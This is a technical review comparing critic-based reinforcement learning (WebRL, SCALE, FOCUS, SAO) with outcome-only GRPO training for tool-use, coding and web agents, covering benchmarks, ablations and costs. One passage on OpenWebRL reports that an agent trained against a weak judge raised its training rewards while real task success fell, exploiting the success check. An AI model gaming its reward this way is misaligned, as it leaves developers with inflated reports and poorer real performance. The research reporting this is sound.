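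These tests are stricter than explained variance over all tasks, but they check the critic only at the end of each attempt, where prediction is easiest. A critic could pass them and still rank early actions badly. After the switch, the critic also has to learn to predict the reward itself instead of how an attempt would compare with its group.

At step 500, Li²SAO answered 67.0% of the problems correctly without tools, compared with 63.6% for GRPO and 61.9% for LiSAO. With Python, Li²SAO scored 64.6%, GRPO 61.8% and LiSAO 63.2%. Li²SAO was already ahead of GRPO at step 100, by 7.4 points without tools and 0.8 points with Python, so Bai and colleagues removed the early deficit without a separate pretraining stage. Its final advantage over GRPO is slightly larger without tools than with them, which does not support the view that the critic helps mainly by separating tool calls.

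### The results side by side

The table gives the main comparisons in tool use, search and coding. It also includes the mathematics result for Li²SAO because it too involves tool use. The number of attempts is per training update unless noted otherwise.

| Method and test | Model | Critic's loss | Critic scores | Sampling budget | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE, BFCL-v4 | Qwen3-8B | Cross-entropy for success, squared error for return | Each step | 8 attempts per task for all methods | 51.75 | GRPO 37.75, GiGPO 47.25 |
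| SCALE, AppWorld | Qwen3-8B | As above | Each step | As above | 49.12 | GRPO 31.71, SeeUPO 50.39 |
| FOCUS, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-9B | Squared error | Each segment | Matched text generation | 55.4 | GRPO 48.2 |
| FOCUS, DeonticBench | Qwen3.5-9B | Squared error | Each segment | Matched text generation | 56.5 | GRPO 52.4 |
| FOCUS, LocBench, top file | Qwen3.5-9B | Squared error | Each segment | Matched text generation | 72.4 | GRPO 70.1 |
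| SAO, SWE-Bench Verified | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not stated separately from PPO's squared error | Each token | 128 tasks × 1, against 16 × 8 for GRPO | 29.8 | GRPO with DIS 27.0 |
| Li²SAO, AIME with Python | Qwen3-4B | Squared error | Each token | 16 tasks × 8, then 128 × 1 | 64.6 | GRPO 61.8 |

The models and tasks differ between rows, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. Little of the evidence concerns critics trained with cross-entropy.

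### Which comparisons isolate the critic

To isolate a critic's contribution, an experiment would have to change only the source of the value estimates and keep the attempts, the unit of credit and the policy update the same. None of the comparisons with GRPO does this. SCALE changes both the unit of credit and the source of the value estimates. FOCUS also changes where the attempts start, and SAO changes the mix of tasks.

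SAO's running-average test is the closest to a direct comparison between a critic and a simple baseline. It still uses one attempt per problem but replaces the critic with the average of the eight most recent rewards on that problem. Accuracy on AIME falls from 97.3% to 79.8%. The model scored 80.4% before reinforcement learning, so training with the running average produced no gain, perhaps because the old rewards came from earlier versions of the policy. GRPO with DIS reached 93.5% without a critic, so the 17.5-point gap greatly overstates what a critic adds over a good alternative.

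The best evidence in tool use that predicting success with cross-entropy helps is SCALE's ablation without the success head. This version kept the squared-error critic and scored 4.0 points below GiGPO on BFCL-v4 and almost the same on AppWorld. Full SCALE beat GiGPO by 4.5 points on BFCL-v4 and 9.0 on AppWorld. However, the ablation only tests adding a second head to an existing critic, on two benchmarks, and part of the gain came from training the shared network rather than from the success credit.

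A cleaner experiment, which Liu and colleagues did not run, would give SCALE a second head trained on the same success labels with squared error. If the results stayed the same, the gain would come from predicting success and not from the choice of loss.

### Memory, rollouts and training time

Hou and colleagues point out that a critic the same size as the policy roughly doubles the memory needed for training. With a common setup for the Adam optimiser, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes for weights, gradients and running averages. An 8-billion-parameter policy then takes about 128 GB and an equally large critic another 128 GB, not counting the memory for long contexts.

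Developers can reduce this overhead by using a critic smaller than the policy, as Jiang and colleagues did with a 4-billion-parameter critic and a 27-billion-parameter policy. They can also freeze the critic's attention layers, as SAO does, which removes the optimiser's memory for those layers. Freezing them also raised SAO's accuracy on AIME from 90.6% to 97.3%, although the difference on BeyondAIME was only 0.3 points.

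A critic does not necessarily reduce the number of attempts needed for training. SAO and GRPO both used 128 per update. But GRPO compares attempts at the same task in groups, and it gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt receives the same reward. If the agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time. With a critic, those failed attempts still produce updates. A critic also allows training on single attempts, which is the only option when a task comes from a real user who will not repeat the request eight times.

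FOCUS needs extra continuations and an environment that can return to a saved state. The matched budget includes the text that the agent generates, but not the critic's computation. Both FOCUS and GRPO used two H200 GPUs for training and four to six H100s for running the agent. FOCUS used one more H100 for its critic, which increased the number of GPUs by 13% to 17%. The paper does not compare total running times.

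SCALE's training iterations took about as long as those of GRPO and GiGPO, and much less time than SeeUPO's. This is plausible because running an agent through many steps usually takes longer than scoring the record afterwards. The main work that iteration times leave out is preparing the critic. SAO needed a large pretraining dataset, and LiSAO, which didn't use one, was behind GRPO for its first few hundred updates. In a short training run, that delay could cancel the critic's advantage.

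## Comparison with outcome-only reward in web navigation

WebRL, a web navigation system from 2024, trains its critic with binary cross-entropy, while several later systems train on final outcomes alone. On the one benchmark they share, WebRL solved 70 of 165 tasks and WebAgent-R1, a later agent without a critic, solved 74. But WebAgent-R1 started from a model that WebRL's developers had released, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the critic helps.

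### How web tasks affect a critic

Live websites change between visits. In *WebGym*, which describes a training environment for agents that work from screenshots, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) note that a shop's homepage may show different products each time, so the same actions can have different results. A critic's predictions can therefore go out of date even if the policy stays the same.

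Websites also block automated visitors. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 51% of 100 failed attempts by its trained agent to access and environment problems. If a site blocks 20% of attempts at random, every success probability falls by a fifth, and a difference of 0.30 between two actions shrinks to 0.24. One-step credit also assigns the failure to whichever action came just before the block. Dropping blocked attempts from the training data fixes both problems, unless the agent's own behaviour, such as very fast clicking, triggers the block. In that case, the critic would never learn that this behaviour reduces the chance of success.

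Many web actions are hard to undo, so developers are mostly limited to self-hosted copies of websites, such as those in WebArena, when they want to run new continuations from the middle of an attempt. On live sites, they have to rely on labels from complete attempts and cannot directly test how well a critic ranks actions from the same prefix.

An agent's actions in one task can affect a later one. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs out of an account in one task and has to edit the account's profile in another. If the training data comes from an older policy that never logged out, the agent cannot learn to log back in. A critic fitted to that data would have the same gap, because the data would contain no labels for logged-out pages.

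Exact repeats of a state are rare, but a program can sometimes recognise near-repeats. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) merge pages from different attempts if their web addresses match after clean-up and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken equivalent actions since the address last changed. In the raw attempts, they found conflicting labels, meaning that the same action on the same page belonged to both a success and a failure, for 39% of the data from live English-language sites and 27% from a Chinese shopping site.

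A critic trained with cross-entropy learns the average of outcome labels copied to each step, but these labels are a problem for methods that treat each one as a judgment of the action. Chen and colleagues trained one agent on copied outcomes and another on step labels derived from the merged pages, using the same preference-learning loss. The first agent succeeded on 27.1% of 300 live-site tasks and the second on 34.4%, a gap of about two standard errors. This result supports step-level credit but does not involve a success predictor, since the step labels come from rules and distances to the goal.

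### WebRL's critic

In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained text-based agents on WebArena's self-hosted sites. Best Practice Critic Optimization came from a different group. The WebRL agent reads the current page's HTML and a history of its actions, which can include notes on what it has found. Training runs in phases, each with 500 new tasks.

A separate 8-billion-parameter model labels each attempt a success or failure based on the instruction, the actions and the final page. Its labels matched WebArena-Lite's own checks 80.8% of the time and human labels on 100 attempts 79.4% of the time.

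The critic starts as a copy of the agent's initial model, with a new output layer. It predicts success at each step, and its loss is binary cross-entropy against the attempt's final result. The advantage of step t combines the one-step change in predicted success with the final outcome:

Aₜ = λ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + (1 − λ)(R − pₜ), with λ = 0.5

This λ works differently from the one in generalised advantage estimation. The outcome keeps half the weight at every step, however long the task, so the critic's influence does not grow with distance from the end. For the four-step attempt used earlier, the advantages are:

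| Step | Predicted success before | Advantage if the attempt succeeds | Advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.55 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 |

The third step gets a little positive credit even in the failed attempt, because it raised predicted success from 0.30 to 0.70. Outcome-only training would penalise it as much as the other three steps.

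The paper's hyperparameter table lists a discount factor of 0.9, but its formulas for the value loss and the advantage contain no discount. If the code applies the discount to the critic's labels, the critic's output is not a probability of success.

#### Limiting the change in the policy

WebRL's policy loss is

(β log [π(a | h)/π_ref(a | h)] − A)²

where π_ref is the policy from the previous phase. The loss is zero when the action's new probability is e^(A/β) times its old one. With β = 0.5, an advantage of +0.375 roughly doubles the probability and one of −0.40 cuts it to 45% of its old value. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the previous phase.

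In a one-phase test, performance fell when β was as low as 0.01, which the developers attribute to overfitting the current data. When the training data included no old attempts, β values of 1 or more also reduced performance, because the policy could hardly change.

#### Choosing tasks

The critic also helps choose the training tasks. After each phase, GPT-4o writes new tasks based on those the agent failed. The critic scores each task's starting page, and the program keeps tasks that score between 0.05 and 0.75. People then remove any that are clearly unreasonable or impossible.

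This is a less demanding use of a critic than step-level credit, since the critic only has to tell hard tasks from easy ones, which critics often do well. But calibration matters because the limits are fixed. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 20% of failures and wrongly rejects 20% of successes, consistent with its accuracy of about 80%. A perfectly fitted critic would then predict 0.2 + 0.6μ for a task with a true success rate of μ. A task the agent can never solve would score 0.20 and pass the filter, so the lower limit would exclude nothing. The upper limit would exclude only tasks with a true success rate above about 92%.

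Reusing old attempts introduces a second bias. To stop the agent from forgetting earlier skills, WebRL stores successful attempts and reuses actions from them whose probability under the current policy is neither too high nor too low. The critic also trains on this data, which contains no failures, so its predictions are too high. Training the critic only on new attempts would avoid this but leave it with less data.

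### WebRL's results and ablations

Qi and colleagues tested the methods on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks. The last four methods in the table started from the imitation-trained model in the second row.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 20.6% | 22.4% |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 28.5% | 27.9% |
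| DigiRL | 30.3% | 31.5% |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 43.0% |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on 23.0% of test tasks after imitation training and 49.1% after training with WebRL. The gains over imitation are far too large to be explained by chance in which test tasks were chosen.

The gap between WebRL and the other reinforcement learning methods is harder to interpret, because the others had less to learn from. Filtered behaviour cloning and advantage-weighted regression used only the attempts from WebRL's first phase, and DigiRL collected its own attempts but only on the first phase's tasks. Like WebRL, DigiRL has critics trained with cross-entropy, so such a critic alone cannot explain WebRL's lead.

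Most of WebRL's final lead over DigiRL may have come from later training phases, which used new tasks. In an experiment on reusing old data, the version of WebRL with the standard filter scored 31.5% after one phase. If this was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was only two tasks ahead of DigiRL at that point. The critic helped choose the new tasks for later phases, but GPT-4o wrote them and people checked them.

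None of the ablations removes only the critic. The first drops the stored attempts. The second is labelled as removing the limit on policy change, but it replaces the whole policy update with imitation, so the agent also loses the critic's advantage estimates and can no longer learn from failed attempts. The third makes both changes. All three did worse than the full system, but the results of the second don't separate the value of the critic from the value of failed attempts.

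Comparing the two simpler baselines, filtered behaviour cloning and advantage-weighted regression, comes closer to isolating the effect of a critic. Both train by imitation on the same recorded attempts, but advantage-weighted regression gives more weight to actions with a higher estimated advantage. It solved nine more tasks than filtered behaviour cloning with Llama and five more with GLM. With 165 tasks, the Llama gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. A similar update lowered success in Digi-Q's ablations, so it is unclear whether weighting recorded actions helps at all.

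### WebAgent-R1

WebAgent-R1 uses no critic, learned judge or store of old attempts. It first trains the agent on 9,460 demonstrations, then applies a multi-turn form of GRPO to 647 WebArena tasks, using the benchmark's own rules to decide success. To save memory, it replaces the HTML of earlier pages with a short placeholder but keeps the full list of actions.

Reinforcement learning without a critic raised Qwen2.5-3B's success on WebArena-Lite from 20.0% after imitation (33 tasks) to 33.9% (56 tasks). When reinforcement learning started from the original model, without demonstrations, success fell slightly from 6.1%. The model often wrote incomplete actions and rarely succeeded, so most groups of attempts probably contained no successes for GRPO to compare with failures. A critic would not have helped much, because its training data would have contained very few successes.

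The Llama-3.1-8B agent reached 44.8%, 2.4 percentage points above WebRL. With 165 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 5.4 points.

The checkpoint this run started from matters more than the margin. To compensate for WebRL's extra training tasks, Wei and colleagues started from a checkpoint that WebRL's developers had released. If it was the final WebRL agent, outcome-only training added about four tasks to the critic-based method's result, which would show only that GRPO can slightly improve an agent trained with a critic. If it was the model after imitation, outcome-only training produced nearly the whole gain from 20.6%, which would show that GRPO can replace the critic.

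### Live websites without a critic

WebGym contains about 292,000 training tasks, and its test set has 1,167 tasks on websites that the agent never visits in training. A model writes a list of criteria for each task, and an attempt earns a reward only if GPT-4o judges that it meets all of them. Bai and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote DigiRL, use one of the simplest possible training rules, which increases the probability of every action in successful attempts and ignores failures. This amounts to filtered behaviour cloning on newly collected data.

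This raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from 26.2% to 42.9%, about 8.6 standard errors. Changes to the tasks and step limits accounted for much of the improvement between versions:

| Training setup | Highest test success |
|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas removed, more weight on hard tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| Tasks sampled evenly from the full set | 38.2% |
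| Same, with shorter step limits | 42.9% |

The figures are peaks on the test set, so they are all somewhat optimistic. The last change cut the step limit from 15 to 10 for easy tasks, from 30 to 20 for medium tasks and from 45 to 30 for hard tasks. Bai and colleagues suggest that the shorter limits improved credit assignment, because training could no longer reinforce a long series of useless actions that ended in success.

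WebGym has one form of step-level credit. It excludes an action from training if the screenshot is identical before and after, even in a successful attempt. This made learning considerably faster. This filter removes clicks that do nothing, which the original model often made, but not clicks that open the wrong product.

OpenWebRL returns to GRPO, which learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Its main agent, built on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, first imitates 412 successful attempts by a much larger model. It then trains on about 2,200 tasks selected from WebGym, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first 90 rounds of this training, with up to 15 steps per attempt, took about 300 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Another 50 rounds allowed up to 30 steps.

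| Test | Original model | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepShop | 33.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% |

The agent became more efficient even though every step in an attempt received the same credit. Over 80 rounds of GRPO, its average attempt on Online-Mind2Web shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The program discards any group in which all attempts get the same reward, which has a similar effect to WebRL's task filter. However, the agent must make the attempts first, whereas an accurate critic could have filtered out many of those tasks in advance.

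When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, training rewards rose while real success fell well below that of the normal run. An agent trained without a critic can therefore still learn to exploit a weak success check. A judge of the same size that they had trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts gave almost the same average success as GPT-4.1 (68.3% against 68.4%).

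Critics are still used in this area. In an overview of training methods, Yang and colleagues list UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent from 2025, as trained with multi-turn PPO.

### Step feedback from rules and checklists

A developer can also give feedback on steps without predicting success. For example, they can write a checklist for each task, with items such as finding the right category, sorting by price and opening the cheapest product. A model then judges after each step whether the agent has made progress on the list.

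Unlike a value, a checklist score does not depend on how good the policy is at finishing the task. It therefore stays valid as the agent improves and can give useful credit before the agent has ever succeeded. But it may penalise a route the list does not cover, such as a direct search that makes the category page unnecessary. It also gives no credit for avoiding risks that are not on the list.

*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds step penalties to a judge's scores for the whole attempt and trains with GRPO. Actions that fail to execute always get a penalty. Other steps avoid one if they change the web address or land on a working button, link or field. Any remaining step is penalised if the screen stays the same or a vision-language model detects no progress. These rules identify wasted actions but not bad decisions, since buying the wrong item with a working button gets no step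 penalty.

The penalty is small, for example 0.001, but it can have a large effect. Suppose four of eight attempts have three penalties each, the other four have none, and the judge gives all eight the same score. If the program adds the penalties to the reward before GRPO rescales it, the attempts with penalties get −1 and the others get +1. A group with four failures and four successes would get the same scores, so training would push as hard to avoid a few wasted clicks as it does to complete the task.

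On WebArena, the trained 32-billion-parameter model solved 38.1% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 27.4% before training. Training used the test tasks, though without their answers, so the 38.1% does not measure performance on new tasks. OpAgent's headline result of 71.6% comes from a different setup that combines several modules, most of which use Google's Gemini 3 Pro with written tips for each site. No experiment compares training with and without the step penalties.

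### Why the scores do not settle the question

| System | Agent's model | Critic | Judge in training | Test | Success before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | Llama-3.1-8B | Cross-entropy | Trained 8B model | WebArena-Lite | 20.6% → 42.4% |
| WebAgent-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | None | Benchmark's rules | WebArena-Lite | 20.0% → 33.9% |
| WebAgent-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | None | Benchmark's rules | WebArena-Lite | WebRL checkpoint → 44.8% |
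| WebGym | Qwen3-VL-8B | None | GPT-4o with criteria | Unseen live sites | 26.2% → 42.9% |
| OpenWebRL | Qwen3-VL-4B | None | GPT-4.1 | Online-Mind2Web | 47.0% → 67.0% |

Outcome-only training produced large gains in all three web-agent systems without a critic. It is unclear whether adding a critic would have produced larger gains or reduced the number of attempts needed.

The size of a gain depends partly on the model's existing ability. In Wei and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 solved 39.4% of WebArena-Lite tasks without any web training, close to the trained WebRL agent and far above GPT-4o's 13.9%. Warm-up data can also change how much reinforcement learning adds. Training on demonstrations with long written reasoning gave WebAgent-R1's 3-billion-parameter agent a higher success rate before reinforcement learning, 24.5%, than training on ordinary demonstrations did. But reinforcement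 learning then raised it only to 30.3%, while the version trained on ordinary demonstrations reached 33.9%.

The text available to the agent has an even larger effect. When OpenWebRL's agent could not see its earlier reasoning, its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was 23.7 points lower than in an otherwise identical run. If two systems give their agents different memories, a comparison between them could easily hide the effect of a critic or create an apparent one.

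### A fair test

The comparison is cleanest on a self-hosted set of sites that the program resets before every attempt. The versions of the agent should differ only in the source of credit, so they should all start from the same checkpoint, trained on the same demonstrations, and have the same tasks in the same order, the same memory and step limit, and the same number of attempts.

WebRL uses its critic both to choose tasks and to assign credit, so the experiment needs four versions, with both uses, each use alone, and neither. The versions without critic credit could subtract the average outcome of a group of attempts from each attempt's outcome, as GRPO does. The policy update should otherwise be the same in all four, including how it uses failures. Where the critic does not choose tasks, a few trial attempts could be used to estimate each task's difficulty, with those attempts counted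 in the budget. All four versions should draw tasks from the same fixed pool, because the choice of tasks would differ by design.

Two further versions would separate the effect of the critic's loss from that of the unit of credit. One would train the same critic with squared error. The other would drop the critic and compute step-level credit from repeated pages, as GiGPO does. SCALE's lead over GiGPO on WebShop does not separate the two effects.

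The judge that supplies training rewards should not also score the final comparison. Fixed checks on the state of the site, with people reviewing a sample, would show whether one version had only become better at satisfying the judge. On live websites, the versions should run at the same time so that a redesign or a new block affects all of them.

WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which is too few for such a test if each agent attempts each task only once. At success rates near 45%, each version needs about 800 independent test attempts for a difference of five points to equal two standard errors. Repeating the same tasks would reduce some of the noise but would not show whether the result holds for other tasks. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same method can differ by several points.
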